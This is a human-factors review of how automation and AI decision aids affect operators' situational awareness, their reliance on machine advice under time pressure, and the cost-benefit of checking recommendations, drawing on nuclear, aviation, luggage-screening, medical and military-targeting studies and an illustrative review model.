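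Experiments with a simulated submarine suggest that limiting automation to analysis does not always protect SA. Chen and colleagues (2017) gave people software that helped them track surrounding vessels but made no decisions. When it ran continuously, performance improved and workload fell, but SA was worse than without it. People had no significant trouble when they returned to manual work.

In a similar task, Tatasciore and colleagues (2021) compared software that recommended classifications of vessels with software that classified them itself. The software that classified vessels itself caused no measurable loss of SA compared with working by hand, but its users were less likely to notice when it went wrong than people who received recommendations. Awareness of the vessels therefore seems to be partly separate from awareness of the software's errors, and a general SA test could miss a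 loss of the latter, which matters most.

Some fielded weapons already go past the boundary. The US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has relatively high automation in gathering data, analysing it and selecting a decision, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, while a person controls whether to carry out the action. An experiment on flying and weapons use gives some support for leaving that last step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual work and full automation with a version in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot released the weapon. Pilots who released the weapon themselves responded faster in a monitoring task than those under full automation. That suggests they stayed more alert, but the computer still chose the target in both conditions, and controlling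 the release doesn't give a pilot independent knowledge of what the target is.

### The dispute over professional crews

Participants in most of these experiments had at most a few hours of practice. A professional may know the task well enough to notice when a machine's answer makes no sense, and may have worked with similar machines for years. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that there is little evidence for the trade-off among such professionals.

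In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only 4 of the 18 experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis used anyone other than students. One of those four used military personnel, but gave them a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situational awareness, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation. Four experiments are too few to support Onnasch and colleagues' finding that expertise made no difference to the trade-off.

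The other part is their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a power plant's control room. Software helped them carry out a test procedure, and every crew worked under four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards. During the test, a valve that should have closed stayed open. The software could not continue, and the crew had to work out that they should close a different valve to block the leak. The stuck valve caused trouble again later, after a disturbance elsewhere in the plant and an automatic reactor shutdown.

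Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situational awareness rose with the degree of automation. They found no effect of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. The trade-off predicts that the crews with the most automation would have the least situational awareness and handle the fault worst. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore warned practitioners to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

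Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and maintained their conclusion. Endsley joined the debate in 2024, mostly agreeing with Wickens, and Jamieson and Skraaning responded again.

One objection is that the software itself never failed, but stopped because the faulty valve had not closed. Wickens and colleagues argue that an aid for managing faults, if it does not itself fail, might well improve how people handle them. A proper test would have the software vanish or suggest a wrong step. Endsley disagrees, because many real failures of automation begin in the equipment or sensors it depends on.

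Endsley seems right that the failure was realistic, but it was also visible. When the software stopped, the crew knew something was wrong and could look for the cause. For the air-defence operator, the equivalent would be a console that showed no label for the aircraft. A console that showed the wrong label with no sign of trouble would be a different problem, which the nuclear experiment did not test.

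The objection to the SA measure is stronger. After each run, the operators rated how important various readings from the plant had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open or closed. The ratings could also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that the operators gave them at the end of the run, by which time the crews might have worked out what was going on.

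Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no SA measure has been adequately validated for this kind of plant, and that they had chosen one that would not interrupt the work. They also called the criticism inconsistent, since errors had counted as evidence of lost awareness in the meta-analysis itself. That complaint is fair, but their questionnaire did not test any of the three levels of SA during the fault, so it is poor evidence that more automation made the crews more aware.

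Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument on sample size. Wickens and colleagues said that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning then added data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments, and calculated that the larger dataset had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. They again found no significant effect of automation on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely for this task, but doesn't rule out a small one.

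The crews' own ratings, however, supported the existence of a trade-off. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), shows a statistically significant increase in operators' reports of out-of-the-loop difficulty in carrying out the procedure as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think such ratings deserve more weight, while Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may simply have disliked the new software or been unfamiliar with it. Both readings are possible. People are poor judges of what they have missed, but experienced operators may notice a loss of spare capacity before it affects their results.

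The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only the part of the trade-off that concerns failures. An earlier experiment in the same slides measured both routine performance and performance after a failure. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure, SA or workload. That counts against the trade-off, but the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, not licensed crews, and they did not have to use the software. In a later study of a highly automated plant, the two researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases and asked process experts to examine them, but concluded that performance had not suffered as expected.

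Endsley also argues that the nuclear crews had no competing tasks and would hardly have been surprised by a stuck valve after the first run. Jamieson and Skraaning deny both points, saying that operators had to deal with several developing problems at once and that many crews did not find the solution quickly even when the valve stuck again.

Endsley's broader evidence comes from aviation. In a list of 26 accidents and incidents linked to automation, 58 per cent involved problems with awareness. This shows that trained crews can lose track of automated systems, sometimes with terrible results. The list cannot show how often this happens, because it leaves out flights on which crews caught the problem. It also does not show that less automation would have led to fewer accidents.

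### Professionals who received wrong advice

The dispute has mostly been about nuclear plants, but experiments with pilots and air traffic controllers are more relevant to military decision support because they tested what professionals do when the machine is wrong.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no icing display, nine had one that showed the state of the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no display. The loss was especially large with the display that gave commands, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. These were trained pilots making decisions under time pressure, and their results match those of Crocoll and Coury and of Rovira and colleagues.

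Sarter and Schroeder's experiment was one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, but it contributed only to the average for routine performance. The average for performance after a failure covered cases in which the machine stopped completely and people had to take over by hand. The pilots in this experiment had a machine that kept working and misled them, so that average does not include the harm. Jamieson and Skraaning's table of experiments with professionals uses the same categories and also omits this harm.

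Air traffic controllers show a similar pattern. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable software than without it. Their performance on this main task got significantly worse when the software was imperfect. There was weak evidence that software prone to missing conflicts did more harm than software prone to false alarms. Controllers were more confident about working without the software when it was imperfect than when it was reliable.

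Both sides cite an earlier experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman with 20 controllers. The controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The meta-analysis therefore recorded no effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning list the experiment as evidence against the trade-off. Endsley reads the same tendency as support for the trade-off. The experiment is weak evidence either way because it had so few participants.

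Other work in realistic settings favours more automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested several levels in a complex control environment during normal and disrupted periods. People felt less workload as automation increased, even during the disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level. Consistency matters to a military unit because a commander can't always choose who is on shift. A medium level also brought much of the benefit. But automation that copes well with outside disruptions may still mislead people when it makes an error itself.

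These results suggest that professional skill helps more with some failures than with others. Trained crews can probably handle a machine that visibly stops, if they have time and know the plant well. Wrong advice from a machine that seems to be working can still mislead them. The evidence for this comes from small groups of pilots and controllers. The studies measured decisions more often than awareness, so they show that professionals can be misled but not exactly what they knew at the time.

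### Breakdowns and plausible wrong answers

Modern AI often gives a wrong answer instead of visibly failing. Software that identifies aircraft from patterns in data usually puts an unfamiliar case into one of its existing categories, perhaps with a high confidence score, and the result looks the same as a correct answer. Slides from a National Academies event list three kinds of automation failure: hardware fails, software fails, or automation behaves in a way that people do not expect because they misunderstand what it is doing. The third kind can happen when nothing is broken, since air-defence software may process the speed, heading and missing transponder signal exactly as its designers intended and still label a friendly aircraft as hostile.

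The average of −0.337 for performance after the machine stops is probably not the best guide to AI decision support, because it measures how well people take over a job when they know they have to. When the machine gives a wrong label, the operator has no such warning and must first discover the need to take over. The experiments with wrong recommendations are closer to this situation. Their results depend heavily on whether the machine provides information or a recommendation, and on how reliable it is.

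Even these experiments differ from real use in ways that could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies submarine and air traffic control tasks, notes that experimenters usually scatter a fixed number of errors at random, so participants can learn how often the software fails but not when. In the field, failures tend to depend on circumstances, such as bad weather or a nearby civilian air route, and experienced operators may learn when to expect them. Laboratory results may therefore understate how well a trained crew can catch errors.

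Most experiments include several failures in one session. People often miss an automated system's first failure and do better on later ones. An operator whose software gets one label in a thousand wrong may face every error as if it were the first, which would make real performance worse than the laboratory average. Software updates could also change when an AI system fails, so that what the crew has learned about its failures no longer applies.

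Researchers have rarely tested what happens when automation works as designed but receives misleading or incomplete information. In a 2024 review of 164 studies of automated driving, Kanaan and Donmez found only two that involved failures caused by interactions between the automation and the systems around it, such as a working program receiving bad data from a sensor. Most studies tested situations in which the automation behaved unexpectedly or handed control back to the driver. An AI targeting aid that relies on an outdated database would be an example of the rarely studied kind of failure. A useful test would give trained crews a wrong but believable answer without warning, freeze the display, and ask what they knew about the target that the software had not told them.

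## What does time pressure do to the way people use machine advice?

The air-defence operator could be short of time for several reasons. She has a short deadline if a single aircraft will reach its release point in 48 seconds. She has a queue if twelve aircraft appear at once, each with a label to accept or reject, because time spent on one leaves less for the others. She has competing tasks if she must also answer the radio and brief her commander. A large attack would probably combine all of these.

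Researchers use "time pressure" for several conditions, including short deadlines and long queues, but most experiments test short deadlines, perhaps because a countdown is easy to program. Queues get much less attention, although they may be more common at work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out that pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not from a time limit on each one. An operator with a queue can choose where to spend her time. She might accept eleven of the machine's labels at a glance and study the twelfth for two minutes, which works well unless the wrong label is among the eleven. A countdown on every decision removes that choice, so countdown experiments cannot show how well people divide their time between cases.

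### Short deadlines

The best-known evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on machine advice comes from a simulated drone task. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets with the help of software, and varied the software's reliability and the time available. Participants followed the software more when they had less time, which improved overall results when the software was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

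Time pressure can help because people with plenty of time often overrule good advice. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes this pattern in earlier work by Rice and Keller. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure reduced this algorithm aversion, so operators tended to comply and equalled or beat the aid. The 2013 experiment varied how hard the targets were to find, and the benefit was smaller for easy targets, presumably because a person who can spot the target at a glance has little to gain from advice.

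People who learn to follow machine advice under time pressure can keep following it when they have more time. In *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010) gave 72 students an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time. Students who had to work fast in the first of two sessions learned that complying worked well, and they went on complying in the second session even if they had time to overrule the aid. Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible cure for under-reliance. But an operator who learned in fast drills to accept every label the software gives might also accept them when she has three minutes to check, or after an enemy has started jamming the software.

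Later experiments in Berlin did not find the same benefit. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per image. They could see only the part of the image inside a small window they moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much they had searched. For half the images, an aid that was 85 per cent accurate gave its verdict first.

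Rieger and colleagues found that people searching bags for weapons were 90.4 per cent accurate with 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent accurate with 5. The aid did not significantly change this drop in accuracy, and there was no sign that people depended on it more when they had less time. The shorter deadline mainly caused them to miss weapons, as accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained one and by 4.0 points for bags that did not. Participants with less time also searched less of the harmless bags before declaring them safe. If the same happened in air defence, a short deadline would increase the risk of letting attackers through more than the risk to friendly aircraft, at least where operators treat "nothing found" as the default answer.

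Two further luggage experiments in 2022 used deadlines of 4.5 and 9 seconds and compared people working unaided with people who had an aid of high or low reliability. The shorter deadline never improved overall performance. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

An aid can still reduce some of the harm from time pressure. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, participants searched simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure made people working without an aid worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it had no such effect on people with a highly reliable aid. The people with the aid searched less, however, which suggests that they were following it without checking it thoroughly. Their performance didn't fall because the aid was usually right. Once again, people and the aid together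 performed worse than the aid alone.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, probably describes the experiment closest to military command. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting software's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. The experiment also varied the software's transparency, meaning how much it showed people about the basis for its advice. Greater transparency made people more accurate at both speeds, but it did not cancel the harm of the shorter deadline. People also need time to read an explanation, which limits how much this kind of display can help an operator with only seconds left.

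### Whether people look before they see the advice

The effect of a shorter deadline seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after they inspect the bag. In the first of the two experiments with deadlines of 4.5 and 9 seconds, participants saw the aid's advice before inspecting the bag, and the shorter deadline hurt their performance, as it did for people without an aid. In the second, participants inspected the bag, then saw the advice, and then made a final decision. The shorter deadline hurt only the people without an aid. Because this comparison is between separate experiments, something other than the order may have contributed.

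One explanation is that people in a hurry stay closer to whichever answer came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that fit this explanation. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of the task, and participants were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation after they had made their own decision, and participants were more likely to accept it when they had more time. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the first answer, which was the AI's in Rastogi's experiment and their own in Cao's.

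If the air-defence console showed its label with the radar track, the operator would rely more on the label as time ran short. If she had to classify the aircraft before seeing the label, time pressure would make her rely more on her own reading. That would be safer if she remembered the radio message about the electrical fault, but more dangerous if she had no information of her own and the software was usually right. Studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that people accept less advice, both right and wrong, when they must commit to an answer first.

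Looking at the problem before seeing the machine's recommendation also takes time. Swaroop and colleagues compared the two orders under time pressure, and people who saw the recommendation first responded faster, with similar accuracy. All three of these experiments used people without expertise in the task.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 expert medical providers, including surgeons and physicians, on 12 simulated trauma cases. The providers had limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. They had no AI help in some cases, an AI summary of the patient's data in others, and both the summary and a recommendation in the rest. Providers were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. The summary alone did not significantly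 improve their decisions.

This is good evidence that AI can help professionals who are short of time. It also fits the idea that advice is safer when it comes late, because the recommendation appeared at the end of the case, when many providers had already decided and could use it to check their answer. But every provider worked under a deadline, so the experiment cannot show how much the deadline changed their use of the advice.

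### More reliance, or just worse first answers?

A person may follow a machine more often under pressure without trusting it more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants gave a first answer after the photographs disappeared. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and gave a final answer with no time limit.

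People changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials after a 2-second look and in 14.8 per cent after a 10-second look. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but they also note that people made more mistakes at first after the shorter look, and so disagreed with the system more often. Their averages imply that first answers were right about 63 per cent of the time after 2 seconds and 68 per cent after 10. This is 48 changed answers for every 100 wrong first answers with the short look, and 46 with the long one. Participants were about as willing to give way to the system in both conditions, but had more occasion to after the short look.

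When the system was wrong, its answer lowered people's accuracy by 44 per cent after a 2-second look and by 31 per cent after a 10-second look. The difference was not significant, but each person saw only two such errors per condition, too few to show whether it was real. People's confidence had a clearer influence. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for people who had been "definitely" sure.

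The pathology study measured the influence of advice on a finer scale. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. The experts did this without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. If *I* is the expert's unaided estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final one, the weight on the advice is

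$$\text{weight} = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-I|+|F-A|}$$

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the AI's estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. An expert who first said 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would have a weight of 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Part of that increase could be noise. Any difference between an expert's two estimates counts as weight on the advice, even if she would have changed her mind without it, and hurried estimates probably vary more. Some of the increase may also have been sensible, because an expert whose judgement gets worse under a countdown should give more weight to a source that the countdown does not affect. Without the AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With the AI, the error was 11.7 points without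 the countdown and 12.2 with it.

The danger is that people follow the AI when it is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert first put an image on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Time pressure did make the errors larger, raising the average in these cases from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, but that difference is tentative because it rests on only 38 cases. The size of an error would also matter little for a label like "hostile", which an operator can only accept or reject.

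### Many decisions and many tasks

When people plan a missile strike, one deadline covers many decisions. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly university students, five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles with missions. They could do it by hand or ask the software for a plan. The software's plan always obeyed the fixed rules, such as using the right type of warhead, but it accounted for only some of the planners' other aims and was usually not the best available. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

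The new orders doubled the odds that people asked for the software's help, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 times. Overall performance did not change significantly. The extra help may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to lower performance.

Participants' comments afterwards are more revealing than the averages. Several realised that they should have used the software after the new orders came, but had felt under too much pressure to think of it. Some had refused to use it because they expected to do better by hand, and Boussemart and colleagues had the impression that the new orders disrupted these people most. The best result under pressure came from a participant who trusted the software, accepted its plan and then improved one pair of assignments. So a sudden loss of time can also lead people to use automation too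 little, especially if they have to remember to ask for it, as they would not with a label that appears automatically.

Another question is whether automation and a heavy workload from competing tasks reduce awareness independently or make each other's effects worse. Suppose a heavy workload alone lowers an operator's score on an awareness test by 1 point, and automation alone does the same. A busy operator with automation would lose 2 points if the effects add up, and more if they worsen each other. She could also lose less, because automation is meant to relieve busy people.

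The Baltic ship simulation is one of the few experiments that tested this directly. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had 16 students steer one route by hand and follow another on autopilot. Half the students had a light workload. For the other half, sounds signalled extra tasks, such as turning the view or memorising a four-digit number. The higher workload and the autopilot each reduced awareness, and the losses added up, so the autopilot did not make up for the extra work.

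That result is weak evidence that the two effects don't multiply. The experiment had eight people in each workload group, too few to detect anything but a large interaction. Müller-Plath and colleagues also tested the two separate effects only in the direction they expected, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance. The students had never navigated a ship, and the experiment used an autopilot, which acts instead of giving advice.

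In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, by contrast, a steady routine made people worse at noticing its failures only if they had other tasks. But that experiment counted the machine errors people caught, while the other measured their awareness of the ship and its surroundings. Extra work might reduce a person's general awareness by a fairly constant amount and still determine whether she checks the machine at all.

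### Tired operators and high stakes

In an experiment with the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, people checked an automated aid's advice more when they were tired, even though checking takes effort. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. One version of the aid only diagnosed faults, and the other also carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Near the end of the second session, which was at night for half the students, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis.

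| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The students may have known they were tired and compensated by being careful, but at night they became slower at a secondary task, and those with the more automated aid had more difficulty when they had to go back to working by hand. They were also free to take three more seconds over each diagnosis. A tired operator with a queue of aircraft might not have time to be as careful.

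The daytime session adds to the limited evidence on the feedback loop between success and checking. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on, and opened only 61.5 per cent of the necessary readings when the aid failed. The nine who caught the error had stayed careful and opened all of them. The groups are small, and the researchers formed them after seeing who made the error, but the pattern suggests that success makes only some people complacent.

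People who have more time do not always use it well. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose a fictional disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was life-threatening and a larger bonus was at risk. This group took longer over its decisions with the AI but followed wrong advice more often.

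Johnson also looked at cases in which a person was right at first and the AI was wrong. People who took longer were more likely to keep their correct answer when the stakes were low, but not when the stakes were high. Under high stakes, they may have spent the extra time doubting themselves. The experiment varied the stakes and not the deadline, and people tend to take longer over hard cases, so its results don't establish what extra time would do. Still, they make it less likely that a longer deadline alone would stop an anxious operator from deferring to a wrong label.

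### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how good the machine was compared with the person. Two of the experiments report enough detail to compare them:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage, 5 and 10 seconds combined (Rieger and colleagues) | 88.3% | 85% | 86.3% |
| Faces, 10 seconds (Hua and colleagues) | about 68% | 92.3% | 79.8% |
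| Faces, 2 seconds (Hua and colleagues) | about 63% | 92.3% | 77.6% |

In the luggage task, people were slightly better than the aid, so they had no reason to follow it more when time was short. Rieger and colleagues give this as one explanation for why their results differ from those of Rice and Keller. They also note that the earlier experiments used much harsher deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. In the face-matching task, the machine was so much better than people that almost any increase in reliance would raise the average score. A shorter deadline lowers people's unaided accuracy but doesn't change the machine's, so it strengthens the case for following the machine, provided that the machine is as accurate as people believe.

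The table also shows why people with a machine so often do worse than the machine alone. They reject some of its correct answers and accept some of its wrong ones. In both tasks, the person and the machine judged the same images, so the person had no information of her own to contribute. The results are therefore not a good argument for removing a person who does have such information.

Experiments also differ in which part of the decision they hurried. Hua and colleagues limited the time for looking at the evidence but not for considering the advice, while Cao and colleagues varied the time for the decision. Shorter times led to more changes of mind in the first experiment and fewer in the second, even though people in both answered before seeing the advice. This may be because people in the first had a poor view of the evidence and plenty of time to reconsider, while those in the second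 had less time to reconsider.

Finally, the effect of a deadline depends on whether it leaves time for a proper check. The students in the life-support simulation needed about 20 seconds to verify a diagnosis, and careful students had time to do so. A 12-second limit would have made most of those checks impossible, even for conscientious students. When there is time for only part of a check, whether it is worth doing depends on how likely it is to reveal an error. The air-defence operator has no time for a full check, so her best protection against a wrong label is what she already knew when it appeared.

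## When is it worth checking a recommendation if time is short?

A partial check is worth making if the benefit of catching errors outweighs the harm from the delay and from rejecting good advice in a hurry. A small model can show when that is likely. All its numbers are illustrative, and neither of the two tempos it uses is taken from a real unit.

Suppose software sends a targeting unit *N* recommendations an hour, and *R* reviewers share them equally. Each recommendation then gets

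$$t = \frac{3600R}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

The software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A check that lasts *t* seconds catches a wrong recommendation with probability

$$d(t) = D\left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{t - t_0}{k}\right)\right) \text{ for } t > t_0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here *t*₀ is the time it takes to open and read a recommendation before any checking starts. *D* is the largest share of errors that a check of any length could catch. The constant *k* is the number of seconds of checking it takes for a reviewer's chance of catching an error to reach about 63 per cent of *D*. Each further second adds less to that chance than the one before.

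In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI saves time, Lijo (2026) takes a similar curve from search theory. If someone searches steadily without knowing where a thing is, the chance that they have still not found it shrinks exponentially over time.

The reviewers approve *Ne*(1 − *d*) errors an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same formula to institutions such as patent offices. The table uses two reviewers, an error rate of 5 per cent, *D* = 0.9, *t*₀ = 5 seconds and *k* = 60 seconds.

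| | 60 recommendations an hour | 600 recommendations an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each check | 120 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Share of errors caught | 77% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations an hour | 3 | 30 |
| Errors caught an hour | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Errors approved an hour | 0.7 | 27.0 |

At ten times the tempo, reviewers face ten times as many errors and miss 90 per cent of them instead of 23 per cent, so nearly forty times as many errors get through.

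The number of errors caught, however, rises only from 2.3 to 3.0 an hour. Naito points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. A commander who counted those errors might conclude that the checks were working as well as ever.

Better software may help less than it seems to. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent and the unit keeps to the slower tempo. If reviewers check as well as before, approved errors also halve. But the unit gains nothing if the share of errors they catch falls from about 77 per cent to below about 54 per cent, which happens in this model when they spend less than about 59 seconds on each recommendation instead of 120. The commander could also lose the gain by using the better software to work faster. At 120 recommendations an hour, the unit would approve about 1.4 errors an hour, twice as many as with the worse software at the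 slower tempo.

### When deferring is better

So far the reviewers have only removed errors, but people also overrule good advice. Let *f* be the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject. If the unit approves everything unchecked, it makes *e* errors per recommendation. If it reviews everything, it makes *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore lowers the total only if

$$e\,d > (1 - e)\,f$$

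At 60 recommendations an hour, checking reduces total errors as long as reviewers wrongly reject fewer than 4.0 per cent of correct recommendations. At 600 an hour, the limit is 0.5 per cent. Reviewers who wrongly reject 2 per cent would cut total errors from 3 to 1.8 an hour at the slower tempo, but raise them from 30 to 38 at the faster one. The case for deferring to the machine is that a hurried reviewer may make more errors than she catches.

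That comparison treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If *C*<sub>A</sub> is the cost of approving a wrong recommendation and *C*<sub>R</sub> the cost of rejecting a good one, the condition becomes

$$e\,d\,C_A > (1 - e)\,f\,C_R$$

With *f* at 2 per cent, review at the faster tempo is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than 3.8 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. At the slower tempo, it is worthwhile if a wrong approval is at least half as harmful as a wrong rejection. A unit that plans strikes on buildings can often look at a rejected target again the next day, while a wrong strike can kill civilians, so even the hurried review might be justified. In air defence, rejecting a correct "hostile" label could lead to the loss of the base, which strengthens the case for deferring to the recommendation.

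A rejection rate of 2 per cent may be optimistic. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants choosing manoeuvres with an automated aid followed 75.3 per cent of its correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of its wrong ones, so *f* was about 25 per cent and *d* about 43 per cent. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but reviewers like these would reduce total errors only if the machine were wrong more than 36 per cent of the time. Trained reviewers might do much better than participants in one laboratory task.

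The condition for deferring is a special case of an older test. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method needs the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. Let *p* be that probability, *M* a miss rate and *F* a false-alarm rate, with *h* for the human and *a* for the automation. The human is the better choice if

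$$p\,(M_a - M_h)\,C_M > (1 - p)\,(F_h - F_a)\,C_F$$

where *C*<sub>M</sub> and *C*<sub>F</sub> are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, compared with a correct decision.

In a hypothetical case, software misses 10 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, while an unaided operator misses 5 per cent and wrongly flags 3 per cent. If one aircraft in a hundred is hostile, the operator is the better choice only if missing an attacker is at least about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in ten is hostile, as might happen during a large attack, that threshold falls to 3.6 times. The choice between the operator and the software can therefore change with the share of aircraft that are hostile, even if their error rates stay the same.

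Approving everything is equivalent to using a detector that misses every wrong recommendation (*M*<sub>a</sub> = 1) and never raises a false alarm (*F*<sub>a</sub> = 0). Putting these values into the test gives the condition under which review is worthwhile.

Anyone using the test needs miss and false-alarm rates that fit the situation, including its tempo. If the check consists of reviewing the machine's answer, the rates must be measured on people who have seen that answer. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment would probably look like better reviewers than they are if they were judged by their unaided error rates.

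### How long a check should last

Delay has a cost too, because targets move and other recommendations wait. Let *c* be the cost of one second of delay. The expected cost of a check that lasts *t* seconds, leaving aside wrong rejections, is

$$c\,t + e\,C_A\,(1 - d(t))$$

One more second costs *c*. It also reduces the expected loss from approved errors by

$$e\,C_A\,\frac{D}{k}\exp\left(-\frac{t - t_0}{k}\right)$$

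This saving shrinks as the check goes on, so the reviewer should stop when it has fallen to *c*. Solving for *t* gives the best checking time:

$$t^* = t_0 + k \ln\left(\frac{e\,D\,C_A}{c\,k}\right)$$

If approving a wrong recommendation is as bad as two hours of delay, the best check with the earlier numbers lasts 106 seconds. Halving the software's error rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent shortens the best check to 65 seconds. The share of recommendations that are both wrong and approved falls by only about a fifth, from 1.33 to 1.08 per cent, because a sensible reviewer uses most of the improvement to work faster. Lijo derives a stricter result for checks that could find every error given enough time. As long as such checks are worthwhile, the share of all drafts that go out with an error does not depend on the AI's accuracy.

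Very short checks are never the best choice, because a check catches nothing in its first five seconds. In this model, the best length for a check shortens to 28 seconds as the error rate falls to about 1.4 per cent. Below that rate, the unit does better not to check at all. If delay did more or less harm, the 1.4 per cent threshold would change, but the 28 seconds would not, because it depends only on *t*₀ and *k*.

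A unit that gets 600 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each, so it should spend more time on some than on others. For example, it could check 60 for 120 seconds each and approve the rest unchecked. The table assumes reviewers wrongly reject 2 per cent of the correct recommendations they check, however long they take. The last row also assumes they can pick out 60 risky recommendations that contain half of all the errors.

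| What the reviewers do | Wrong ones approved an hour | Good ones rejected an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything unchecked | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Check all 600 for 12 seconds | 27.0 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| Check 60 at random for 120 seconds | 27.7 | 1.1 | 28.8 |
| Check the riskiest 60 for 120 seconds | 18.5 | 0.9 | 19.4 |

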